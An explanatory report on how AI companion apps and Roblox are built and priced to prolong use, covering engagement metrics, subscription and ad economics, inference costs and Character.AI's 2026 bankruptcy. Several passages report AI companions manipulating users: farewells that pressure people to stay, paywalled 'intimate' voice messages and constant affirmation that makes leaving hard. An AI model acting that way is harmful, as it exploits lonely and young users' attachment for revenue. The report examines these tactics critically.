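# How AI companion and gaming platforms are designed to prolong use, and why long use pays

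## What these platforms are and how their use is measured

People use AI companion apps and online game platforms for company and entertainment, usually without paying and often for hours at a time. A companion app offers AI characters built for a continuing relationship or role-play rather than for a task. An online game platform gives each player one account with access to many games, most of which people play together. Both kinds of company often earn more when customers return daily and stay longer, and many features of their products encourage customers to do so.

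Character.AI is a well-known companion app. Two former Google engineers founded the company in 2021. The app has over 20 million monthly users, according to Lee and Joseph in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI*. Replika, an older companion app, dates from 2017. The obvious example of a gaming platform is Roblox, where users build the games as well as play them. It had 138 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to Takahashi (2026) in *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%*.

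The distinction between a companion and an ordinary chatbot is partly legal. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) says that a general assistant answers a question and the session closes, while a companion remembers earlier conversations and brings up subjects unprompted. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a person's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. New York's narrower test requires a system to retain information between sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and carry on a dialogue about personal matters. Both states exclude customer service bots, and California also excludes bots inside video games.

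### An ordinary session

A Character.AI user picks a character to talk to, such as an anime figure, a historical person, a therapist or a gangster. Another user created that character by filling in a form. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the site, lists the form's fields, among them a name, a description and a greeting. The greeting opens each new conversation, so the user doesn't have to start it. The model answers each of her messages in the character's voice, and the conversation can go on for as long as she keeps typing. If she stops, she can continue the same scene the next day.

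A Replika user talks to a single character, while Character.AI users can keep any number of chats going with any number of characters. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on Character.AI, notes that users also get emails from characters they have not met yet, which it calls a growth-hacking technique. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It has barred under-18s from chatting with its characters since November 2025, so most figures on its teenage users describe the product before that date.

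A session on Roblox starts with an avatar, the figure that represents the player on screen. The player dresses the avatar once and uses it in most games, which Roblox calls "experiences". The home screen recommends games, so a player who gets bored with one can easily switch to another. When players join a game, Roblox places them in the same copy of it as their friends, and a feature called Party lets up to six friends move together from one game to the next. Roblox's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report the company files with the US securities regulator, gives an average of more than 24 different experiences per user per month in 2025.

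A chat with an AI character or an evening on Roblox has no natural end, unlike a film or a chess game. It continues until the user or a parent stops it. Both products also keep something for the user to come back to, either a character who "remembers" them or an avatar with a wardrobe and a list of friends. Both are free to join.

Much of what draws a Roblox player back, though, is other people, who log off to eat and sleep, while a companion app can reply at any hour.

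### From coins to free entry

The older half of this history concerns how people paid for games. Around 1980, an arcade machine took a coin for each play. Its owner earned the most when games were exciting and short, because a player who lasted an hour on one coin kept others from paying to play.

Online games of the late 1990s and 2000s made publishers depend on players renewing their subscriptions. *World of Warcraft*, which opened in 2004, charged about $15 a month however long a person played, and its publisher kept adding to a game that had no ending. Free-to-play games, such as Roblox, which opened in 2006, then dropped the fee. The model spread quickly on phones after October 2009, when Apple began to let free apps sell items. Most players of these games pay nothing, and the publisher relies on purchases by the rest and sometimes on advertising.

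In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' sentences into questions. He was alarmed when people confided in it. Microsoft launched the chatbot Xiaoice in China in 2014 as a friend rather than an assistant. Chatbots before large language models relied heavily on rules or stored replies, and a persistent user could discover what they were unable to handle. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to generate new sentences, removed most of that limitation. When Character.AI opened its test version to the public in September 2022, a user could invent a character in a few minutes and talk to it indefinitely without anyone having written its lines.

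Companion apps adopted the free-to-play model, which was by then standard for phone apps. Character.AI is free to use, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras. Replika has offered a "friend" for free and charged for a "partner" or a "spouse".

### The measures

"Engagement" is the industry's general word for how often, how long and how intensely people use a product. The term is too vague for comparing companies, so narrower figures are more useful. The table shows these figures for an imaginary companion app with 1,000 registered accounts.

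| Measure | What it counts | In the imaginary app |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users (DAUs) | Accounts that open the product on a given day, usually as an average over a period | 200 accounts on an average day in June |
| Monthly active users (MAUs) | Accounts that open it at least once in a month | 400 accounts in June |
| Session length | Time from opening the product to leaving it | 400 visits a day totalling 12,000 minutes, or 30 minutes a visit |
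| Time per day | Total time in a day, divided by a number of users | 12,000 minutes across 200 daily users, or 60 minutes each |
| Retention | The share of new users who are active on a given later day | Of 100 people who join on 1 June, 8 use the app on 1 July: day-30 retention of 8% |
| Churn | The share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period | Of 40 subscribers on 1 June, 2 cancel by the end of the month: 5% |

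Roblox's 138 million daily users were up from 123 million in the previous quarter but down from 152 million a year earlier. The yearly comparison is fairer because Roblox usually sees more use in June, July and August. Roblox counts accounts rather than people, so a child who logs in on two accounts in one day counts twice.

Long sessions and high retention don't always go together. A briefly popular game may hold players for three hours at a sitting but lose nearly all of them within a month. Roblox has recently adjusted its recommendations to favour games with better long-term retention over games that bring in money quickly, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026).

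Companies rarely publish churn, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it. Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* puts the average lifetime of a paying user at 27 months. If payers left at a constant rate, about 3.7% (one in 27) would leave each month. The actual rate is probably less even, with many people leaving early and a loyal core staying for years.

Under freemium pricing, basic use is free and some users pay for more. In 2025 about 1.8 million of Roblox's 127 million daily users, or 1.4%, paid on a given day. That share understates how many people ever pay, because most payers don't buy something every day. Roblox had 36.7 million paying accounts a month at the end of 2025. According to its annual report for 2023, average daily sales were $0.14 per daily user and $11.32 per daily payer. For companion apps, Rijo cites an estimate by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer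 than 5% of users subscribe.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users different versions of a live product and compares their behaviour. Suppose it shows a daily streak counter to 50,000 new users and hides it from another 50,000. On day 30, 22% of those who saw the counter are active, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large in groups of that size, so the counter very likely caused it.

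A dark pattern is an interface that alters choices or information in ways that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. A subscription that takes one tap to start and seven screens to cancel is a clear example. Many features that keep people playing are not dark patterns. Saving players' progress, for instance, makes them more likely to return, but it is also something they want the game to do.

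### Average time per day

Most of the confusion about hours comes from the phrase "average time per day", because the same use produces different averages depending on whom the company counts. The imaginary app's users spend a total of 12,000 minutes on it in a day. That averages 12 minutes across all 1,000 registered accounts, 30 minutes across the 400 people who open the app at some point in the month, and an hour across the 200 who open it that day. If half of those 200 leave after two minutes without typing anything, the other 100, who each send at least one message, average 118 minutes.

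The best-known usage figure for Character.AI is an average of two hours a day, but sources differ on which users it covers. In March 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2023), announced its investment in the company and wrote that millions of users spent two hours a day on the platform on average. Quartz later reported the same claim from the company itself, as of August that year. Tech Newsday gave it as the average for people who had sent a first message. Business of Apps' *character.ai Revenue and Usage Statistics (2024)* (2024) applied it to "active users" and noted that the company had never defined the term. Tech Newsday's wording is secondhand, but it is the most useful of the four because it specifies who is in the average.

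A company spokesperson also gave a much smaller number, over 29 minutes per visit, in Axios' *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (2023). Both figures could be right, since four visits of 29 minutes add up to almost two hours. The per-visit figure may also include people who looked at the site briefly without writing anything. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right without the underlying data.

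Roblox is clearer about its arithmetic. Users spent 123.9 billion hours on the platform in 2025, or about 339 million hours a day, and dividing that by 127 million daily users gives 2.7 hours each. This average covers only the accounts that logged in on a given day, not everyone who uses Roblox. A child who plays only on Saturdays, for three hours, counts as a three-hour user that day and is left out of the average on other days, although she averages 26 minutes a day over the week.

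The Roblox figure overstates active play because the hours include time spent building games and dressing avatars, as well as some idle time that the company's tracking can't separate out. It can also understate how long each person spends on the platform, because someone who splits an evening between two accounts counts as two lighter users.

Any average also hides how much use varies between users. Reports of teenagers spending as long as seven hours a day on Character.AI partly motivated *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. Those reports concern the heaviest users, so an average of 80 or 120 minutes neither confirms nor refutes them.

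### Three claims to keep apart

Arguments about these products tend to combine three separate claims: that firms gain from long use, that design causes it, and that it is harmful. Each could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Accounts, prices and costs can show whether firms gain from long use. The gain may vary by user. For example, someone who chats all night on a free plan may bring in less than the computing costs. A firm can also profit from long use that it did nothing special to encourage, if people simply like what it sells.

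Usage figures can't show whether design causes long use. Keen players spend more time in a game and therefore meet more of its streaks, rewards and notifications, so heavy use and heavy exposure to these features would go together even if the features had no effect. Experiments, above all A/B tests, are much better evidence, but the companies run most of them and publish few. A company's stated intentions are also evidence, but weaker. For example, Roblox wrote in its shareholder letter that it expected a new technology called SLIM to bring "material improvements in engagement and session length", but this forecast doesn't show whether SLIM had that effect. SLIM also makes games run better on cheap phones, and a design can lengthen sessions by making the product better.

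Long hours of use are at most a reason to check for harm to a person's sleep, schoolwork, friendships, mood or money. Compulsive use means use that a person finds hard to control and continues despite harm, and the number of hours alone does not establish it. A student who has tried and failed to give up forty minutes a day may have a real problem, even if a housebound man who talks to his Replika for three hours a day is better off for it, as he may be. When heavy users are lonely or unhappy, the app may not be the cause, since people may turn to a companion app because they already feel that way.

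## The economic argument that longer use raises revenue

How much a company gains from an extra hour of use depends on how it charges. On an ad-funded product, the hour brings in money directly because the user sees more ads. An extra hour from a subscriber brings in nothing that day and pays off only if it makes her more likely to renew. In a free game, an extra hour gives the company another chance to sell the player something. For a companion app, every hour also costs the company money, so the economic case for long use is weaker than it is for games or social media, and for some users longer use doesn't pay at all.

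### How time becomes money

Suppose an app shows ten ads an hour and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. Each hour of use then earns the company 5 cents, and a user who stays twice as long brings in about twice as much. At established advertising businesses, revenue can grow faster than use. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that Meta reported an 8% rise in engagement and a 22% rise in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Longer use can't explain all of that revenue growth, because ad prices and targeting also change.

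Companion apps have relied mainly on subscriptions, which earn little per hour of use. ARK Invest's *Is AI Companionship The Next Frontier In Digital Entertainment?* (2024) estimated their revenue at about 3 cents per hour. The investment firm's totals, $30 million a year from 1.2 billion hours, give a similar 2.5 cents. The firm forecast 10 cents per hour by 2030, or 16 cents if advertisers come to treat companions like social media. ARK is an investor enthusiastic about the sector, so its estimate for 2024 is more useful than its forecasts.

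Purchases depend less directly on time. A Roblox player who plays with friends every evening has more reason to buy her avatar a jacket than someone who visits twice a year, and she sees the shop more often. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) cites earlier research in which better-rated mobile games were used more, which led to more in-app purchases.

An app can make money from long use by limiting free messages, after which users must pay or wait. Casual users never reach the limit, so the people who face this choice are those who most want to continue. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that discourage users from leaving, described such limits. Replika and the companion app Kindroid sell unlimited messaging and better memory, according to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). Character.AI's paid plan has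 included better memory, faster replies and chats without ads.

ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion, combines these methods. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced ads in February 2026, free users could avoid them by subscribing or by accepting fewer messages a day. Someone who wants more free messages therefore has to see ads.

### Lifetime value

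Subscription businesses connect retention to money through lifetime value, the profit they expect from a user before that user leaves. The simplest version of the formula is:

Lifetime value = monthly margin ÷ monthly churn

The margin is what remains of a month's payment after the cost of serving the user. If a subscriber has a $5 monthly margin and a 10% chance of leaving each month, the company expects $5 from the first month, $4.50 from the second, $4.05 from the third and so on, for a total of $50. If the chance of leaving falls to 8%, the total rises to $62.50.

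Cutting churn by two percentage points raises the subscriber's value by a quarter, from $50 to $62.50, as much as increasing the margin from $5 to $6.25 would. The effect on profit can be much larger. If the company spends $45 on advertising to win each subscriber, its gain per subscriber rises from $5 to $17.50. A firm may therefore put more work into a feature that keeps a few more people each month than into a price rise.

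The formula for lifetime value leaves out interest and treats churn as constant, although new subscribers usually leave faster than old ones. It also has no term for hours of use, so longer use raises lifetime value only if it lowers churn or leads people to spend more. Heavy users may well stay subscribed longer, but they may use the product heavily and stay subscribed because they like it. In that case, lengthening everyone's sessions would not produce the same loyalty.

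How often subscribers use an app may matter more for revenue than how long they use it. A subscriber who chats for ten minutes every night has a reason to renew, and three hours a night may not give her a much better one. In any single month, the most profitable subscriber is the one who pays and never opens the app, but she will probably notice the charge and cancel.

### When longer use loses money

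The company pays for the computing behind each reply from a language model, whether or not the user pays. This inference cost can make long use unprofitable. For example, if a subscriber pays $10 a month and an hour of conversation costs the company 5 cents, the company loses money on her after 200 hours, or about 6.7 hours a day over a 30-day month.

| Hours per day | Inference cost per month | Left from the $10 fee |
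|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $8.50 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| 6.7 | About $10 | About zero |
| 8 | $12.00 | A loss of $2.00 |

Other costs lower the break-even point. If an app store keeps 30% of the $10 fee, the company receives $7 and breaks even at 4.7 hours a day. A free user who sees no ads costs money from the first minute. ARK estimates revenue of 3 cents per hour across all users, so at a cost of 5 cents per hour, the company would lose money on the average hour.

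Current token prices give a rough check on the 5 cents. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a user sends 60 messages in an hour, and for each one the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation and writes 150. That makes 189,000 tokens. American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Fortune (2026), so the hour would cost about 13 cents. A companion app can get well below that by running a smaller model and by storing its work on earlier messages instead of repeating it, so 5 cents is plausible, although it isn't a measured cost.

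Prices have fallen steeply. Ramp's figure was $1.15 in March 2026, though part of the fall since then came from customers switching to cheaper models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The rate of decline depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

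According to a case study by the chipmaker AMD, the graphics chips that run Character.AI's models had become its largest operating cost, and the company halved its cost per token after moving to AMD's chips. AMD has an interest in promoting its chips, but the size of the saving is believable given the wider trend. Companies may spend such savings on larger models, longer memory or voice calls rather than keep them. Character.AI said the new chips would let it offer more advanced models.

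If an hour of use cost the platform 1 cent, a $10 monthly subscription would cover 1,000 hours, more than there are in a month. Cheaper computing therefore removes a reason to discourage very long use. It also makes advertising more attractive. ARK expected companion apps to depend less on subscriptions as inference costs fell. In Ji and colleagues' mathematical model of a single dominant AI platform, cheaper computing leads the platform to improve its service and show fewer ads to some users, but its total advertising revenue can still rise because each remaining ad is worth more.

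Until costs fall that far, a company can limit its heaviest users, give them a cheaper model or charge them by the message. It can also try harder to turn free users into subscribers. In the model from *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026), a higher cost of serving free users makes it more worthwhile to show an ad-free answer to someone close to subscribing, because it might persuade her to subscribe.

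Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a popular platform can still be unprofitable. In its bankruptcy papers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company described "a large and engaged user base" but cash flows too small to support the business. It blamed high costs, potential legal liabilities and dealings with regulators, so the cost of inference was at most part of the problem.

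### Other gains from use

Conversations are useful training data. When a user rewrites a reply, asks for another one or abandons a chat, the company learns something about which replies people like. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* describes a loop in which intimate conversations help refine the model, and the better model then leads users to disclose more. The value of additional data probably declines, since the company learns less from the five-hundredth hour with one user than from the first hour with someone new.

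Regular use can also become a habit, so the company relies less on advertising or new features to bring users back. The longer people use a platform, the more they would lose by switching to a competitor. A Roblox player would leave behind friends and purchases, while a companion user would lose a shared history, which is harder to replace than a character's name and description. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, said that a character rebuilt on another service "would not feel like the same companion I had known". A company whose users feel that way can raise prices or require a subscription for memory with less risk of losing them.

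Free-to-play games have a further reason to keep large numbers of people playing, because a small minority may provide most of the revenue. In a hypothetical game with 1,000 players, 980 spend nothing, 15 spend $10 a month and 5 spend $200 a month. Those five bring in $1,000 of the $1,150 monthly total. The publisher can't be sure in advance who the heavy spenders will be, so it has reason to keep everyone playing until some of them start to spend. Non-paying players are also useful as opponents, teammates and an audience for the outfits that others buy for their avatars. But heavy spenders aren't necessarily heavy users, since a busy adult may buy his way past a stage that a teenager with no money plays through for forty hours.

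### Use that people would not choose on reflection

Prolonging use is troubling because people sometimes use these products for longer than they want to. Companies mostly observe what people do, and a long session looks the same in the data whether the user enjoyed it or couldn't make herself stop.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having an impulsive side and a reflective side that conflict. The impulsive side continues to the next item whenever the last one was tempting. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, but during a session it decides whether to continue only when the impulsive side isn't already doing so. The model concerns feeds of posts and videos, but a chatbot's reply or a new round of a game could take the place of a post or video.

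In an invented example, a user wants ten items on average. Each is worth 2 points to her until she has had enough, and each takes time that would be worth 1 point elsewhere. Without temptation, she consumes ten items and comes out 10 points ahead. Now suppose every item has a 90% chance of pulling her on to the next. She consumes nine more on average after she has had enough, so her sessions nearly double in length while her gain shrinks to 1 point. At 92% she would lose by visiting, so on reflection she decides to stay away altogether. The company would see her engagement rise and would have no warning before she quit.

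Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants its users to be happy but makes this mistake because it takes time spent as a sign of satisfaction. A company that earns money from the time users spend has less reason to look for the mistake. Users in the model also have a good deal of foresight. Someone who keeps expecting tonight's session to be short won't quit at 92%, and can go on losing for much longer. Experiments can test how common such conflicts are, and in one, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that self-control problems account for a substantial part of social media use.

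Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox" in which people come to a companion app to feel less lonely, but its developer can profit when they remain lonely and keep coming back. The title adapts the theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a better life but stands in the way of it. They argue that constant affirmation makes the app hard to leave, that the company can change the character or its price at will, and that time with the app displaces the effort human friendships require.

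Muldoon and Parke describe how attachment can lead to a sale. Some users received a voice message from their companion, with a note that sending it felt "a bit intimate", but had to pay to listen. Muldoon and Parke also object to Replika's advertising, which they say has targeted lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

These examples show that companies have tried to sell to lonely people through their attachment, but not that the apps make people lonelier or that users who stay lonely bring in more money than users who recover. *Cruel companionship* is a work of theory and measures neither. It accepts that a service people value can benefit both users and companies up to a point, and that not every user is at risk. Companion apps can also make money from users who aren't lonely. Someone with plenty of friends may keep paying for a story she enjoys, much as happily married people keep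 reading romance novels.

### Whether competition restrains companies

If one app tries to limit overuse by suggesting a break after an hour and its rival doesn't, some users will spend their second hour on the rival. The first company loses revenue and data, and those users don't get any more rest. On this argument, restraint by a single company achieves little, and competition pushes all companies towards whatever holds attention best.

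Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, find that longer use raises revenue only under some conditions. They define an addictive service as one that is less worthwhile to join but makes each extra minute more tempting once a person has joined. A company that earns from attention wants to increase that temptation without making the service so bad that people refuse to sign up. Competition affects both decisions, because users can join a rival instead and the company can try to win the time they spend there.

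When people have little time to spare, competition makes products worse. If someone has two free hours a day, a monopolist would get both with a decent product and has nothing to gain by degrading it. With two companies, each can take minutes from the other by making its product more addictive but worse. If both do so, each still gets an hour, and the user has two worse products. When people have plenty of time, the result can be the opposite, because a monopolist can make its service almost bad enough to drive people away, while a company with rivals has to offer something better.

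Ichihashi and Kim also find that if making a product more addictive is expensive enough, companies can all earn more by agreeing to a common limit on addictiveness, even though none would gain by adopting it alone. An industry might therefore welcome a rule that imposes the limit on every company.

In their model, fixed prices remove the incentive to prolong use, because a company that earns the same fee for ten minutes as for ten hours gains nothing from the extra time. That conclusion applies poorly to monthly subscriptions. The model leaves out renewals, which give the company a reason to encourage habitual use. It also assumes that people can see how addictive a service is before they join, which thirteen-year-olds may struggle to do.

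The main reply to the competition argument is that manipulation erodes trust in a company and later reduces its revenue. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises not to optimise for time spent and to put trust ahead of revenue. The Advisor Perspectives column expresses doubt that OpenAI can keep the promise, and notes that outsiders would struggle to check it. The experiments in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) give some support to the idea that users punish manipulation. Farewells that pressured people to stay also made them more inclined to abandon the app.

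Whether that deters a company depends on how many people leave. The subscriber in the earlier example, with a $5 margin and 8% churn, is worth $62.50. If a manipulative feature raises the margin to $6 but also raises churn to 10%, her lifetime value falls to $60 and the company is worse off. If churn rises only to 9%, her value rises to about $67 and the feature is profitable. Revenue goes up in the first month in both cases, so the feature may well look better in a two-week A/B test, and a company that is running out of cash may not be able to wait for the rest of the evidence.

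## What company filings, statements and finances show

Roblox publishes more about its users' time and money than any companion app does. Its sales have risen and fallen with the number of people who play each day, but a link to how long each person plays is much harder to find. Character.AI's users averaged two hours a day, but that didn't bring in enough money to pay for the computing.

### Hours and sales at Roblox

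Roblox earns most of its money by selling Robux, the currency players spend inside its games. It reports this income both as bookings, which count the money when players pay it, and as revenue, which spreads most of the same money over the 27 months that an average payer stays. Revenue therefore responds more slowly when spending changes. In 2025 Roblox had bookings of about $6.8 billion on 123.9 billion hours of use, or 5.5 cents an hour.

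The company's growth that year allows a rough test of whether longer use brings in more money. Players spent 39.6 billion hours on Roblox in the third quarter, 91% more than a year earlier, according to WN Hub's *Roblox reports third-quarter results that surpass expectations* (2025). Daily users and bookings both rose 70%, to 151.5 million and $1.92 billion respectively. The average daily user therefore spent about 12% more time on the platform, while bookings per daily user stayed about the same.

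The extra time may still have been worth something to Roblox. Daily users grew by 108% in the Asia-Pacific region but only 32% in the United States and Canada, according to GamesBeat's *Roblox had 151M daily active users in Q3 2025*. North American players spend far more on average, so this shift might have lowered bookings per user if people hadn't been playing longer. The number of monthly payers grew by 88%, faster than the number of users, which is consistent with time on the platform turning players into customers. But the average payer spent about 10% less.

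In 2026 the growth went into reverse.

| Roblox, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 151.5 million | 138 million | Down 9% |
| Bookings | $1.92 billion | $1.7 billion | Down 12% |
| Bookings per daily user | $12.70 | $12.30 | Down 3% |
| Revenue | $1.36 billion | $1.57 billion | Up 16% |
| Net loss | $257 million | $230 million | Down 11% |

Again, most of the change in bookings came from the number of users. Revenue rose because Roblox was still counting money that players had paid during the boom. The same delay helps explain why the company reported a $230 million loss in a quarter when, as Takahashi notes, its operations brought in $395 million in cash.

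According to Mobilegamer.biz, the quarter was weaker because Roblox had no new games to match the 2025 hits *Grow a Garden* and *Steal a Brainrot*, and because its spending on safety and moderation tools had reduced engagement. So Roblox has made at least one set of changes that reduced use, though it made them while facing lawsuits over child safety.

Roblox is asking investors to be patient, betting that young players who spend little now will spend more as they grow up. A company profile from the City University of New York's journalism school (CUNY, 2025) describes one such player, a girl called Giselle who plays very often but gets Robux about once a year, sometimes by making her father a slideshow to justify the purchase. If players like her do spend more later, the hours they play now could pay off years from now, which comparing hours and bookings within a single quarter wouldn't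 show. But the bet hasn't paid off yet, and another CUNY article (2025) reports that the company's net loss widened slightly in the quarter when hours nearly doubled.

Roblox also pays developers partly for the time people spend in their games. Under Creator Rewards, launched in July 2025, a developer earns a fixed sum when someone who has recently spent money plays a game for at least ten minutes, provided it is among the first three games that person plays that day. Playing for longer earns the developer nothing more from this reward. The programme therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to bring paying customers back each day than to keep people playing for hours.

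Some investors treat total hours as a sign of what Roblox is worth. The investor newsletter TSOH Investment Research (2026) argued in *Roblox* that the platform was undervalued at about $24 billion, partly because people had spent some 135 billion hours on it over the year to August 2026, compared with about 195 billion on Netflix. However, Netflix, which charges nearly everyone who watches, took in about $45 billion in 2025, more than four times as much per hour as Roblox, where most players pay nothing.

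### MiniMax and Chai

MiniMax, the Shanghai company that makes the companion app Talkie, had to disclose its finances when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, averaged about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. The two apps brought in about $19 million in that period, roughly a third of MiniMax's revenue. This works out to about 10 cents a month per monthly user.

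MiniMax's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as computing, was under 5% on its consumer products and about 69% on selling access to its models to other businesses. The consumer figure includes Hailuo, a video generator that is expensive to run, so Talkie's margin may be higher. Even so, MiniMax had millions of companion users and made nearly all its gross profit from other products.

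Chai, an older companion app from a small company in Palo Alto, seems to do better. In early 2025 its founder, William Beauchamp, said on the technology podcast Latent Space, in the episode *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, that it had 1.4 million daily users. The hosts put its revenue at over $22 million and its staff at 11, and called it "remarkably profitable". If the $22 million is a yearly figure, Chai's revenue was about 4 cents a day per daily user, compared with about 13 cents at Roblox. Chai is private and publishes no accounts, so its profitability is harder to judge than MiniMax's.

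Beauchamp has spoken openly about first building bots that gave news and recipes, which nobody used. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and the next day he found that the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He concluded that people wanted conversation for its own sake, and began to take Instagram rather than Google as his model. He used time spent as evidence of what people liked, which is reasonable, and also set the company's direction by it.

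Chai Research's *Applied Research*, on the company's website, says that only better AI increases "metrics such as monetization and engagement". It presents both as results of better AI and doesn't state that one causes the other. The company also ranks its models by how engaging users find them, so "better" partly means more engaging.

### Character.AI's income and costs

Investors once expected far more from Character.AI than from Chai. In 2023 Character.AI raised $150 million in a round led by a16z that valued it at $1 billion. A year later Google rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Futurism, and Character.AI began to move away from building its own models.

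On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American business keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In a sworn declaration that followed about the company's finances, its chief executive, Colin Adams, wrote that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

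That is the same two hours a day that a16z announced in March 2023. Rijo points out that Adams didn't say whether the average dates from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. The figure is unlikely to have stayed the same through that and three years of other changes, so Adams may have been repeating an old number.

The money is better documented than the hours.

| Character.AI, 2026 | Per month |
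|---|---|
| Subscriptions (August) | $2.8 million |
| Advertising (August) | $2.5 million |
| Computing (average, January to August) | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits (average, January to August) | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss (August) | $8–9 million |

Income was growing quickly. Subscriptions had brought in only $0.6 million a month in January 2024. Advertising income rose from $0.5 million in July 2025, its first full month, to $2.5 million in August 2026, even though the company lost its teenage users during that time. Computing costs fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, which draws on 404 Media's reporting. The company had moved to cheaper chips and begun adapting openly available models instead of developing its own.

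Even in its best month, the company still earned only about 76 cents for every dollar it was spending on computing, and it also had to pay its staff. If all 12 million users had been on the app for two hours every day, each hour a user spent there would have cost about 1 cent in computing and brought in about 0.7 cents. If only a quarter of them used it each day, which is a guess, the figures would be about 4 cents and 3 cents.

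Shorter sessions would have reduced the computing bill but also the number of ads people saw. They might have helped the company's finances if the people with the longest sessions neither paid nor saw many ads. Adams's figures don't break down income by how long people used the app, so they don't show whether heavy users were the company's most or least profitable customers.

Longer use became more valuable to Character.AI when it moved into advertising, which provided nearly half of its income by August 2026. Rijo thinks the two-hour average made the app attractive to advertisers. Much of the growth in ad income may also have come from showing more ads per hour or charging more for them, since Character.AI agreed new terms with an advertising company in March 2026.

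### Why Character.AI failed

The company has blamed its bankruptcy on several things. Adams wrote that it had always "struggled with profitability" and that its technology was expensive to operate. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), he listed legal and regulatory problems first and operational ones last. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasises high development costs and reports debts of more than $50 million.

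Computing and salaries together cost Character.ai about $9.5 million a month, $4.2 million more than it earned in August. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even apart from its legal costs.

The legal costs were real, though, and the lawsuits also hurt the company in other ways. Families had sued over the deaths and injuries of children who used the app, and in January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue a company over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. Many employees also left because they doubted the company would survive.

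The loss of investors probably explains the timing. Character.AI had $59.4 million in cash around the time it filed, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). That would have covered about seven months of losses. Koebler argues that plenty of AI companies lose more and carry on because someone keeps funding them. Character.AI cost too much to run without new money, and it couldn't raise any, at least partly because of the lawsuits. It is hard to say whether another two years of funding would have made it profitable, but its income was rising and its computing costs had halved since 2024.

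Long use contributed to the company's failure by raising its monthly computing bill and helping to make the app a target for lawsuits. In the best-known case, described in Harrison Dupré's (2026) *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son after he had talked extensively with the app's characters for months. Her lawsuit concerned what the characters had told him as well as how much he talked to them, so a company with equally long sessions but safer characters might have avoided much of the legal trouble.

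### What buyers would pay for the users

The Walt Disney Company made the first bid, offering $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, but it did not want to run the app. Disney had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees. An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a contract on 16 November to buy the app for $10 million.

That contract depended on a court order allowing the company to transfer users' chats without asking them again, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The condition makes commercial sense because users have less reason to stay with a character that has lost their shared history. In October, before there was a contract, 40 state attorneys general asked the court to attach privacy and safety conditions to any sale. They pointed out that 2.1 million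 American accounts belonged to users who had said they were under 18, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

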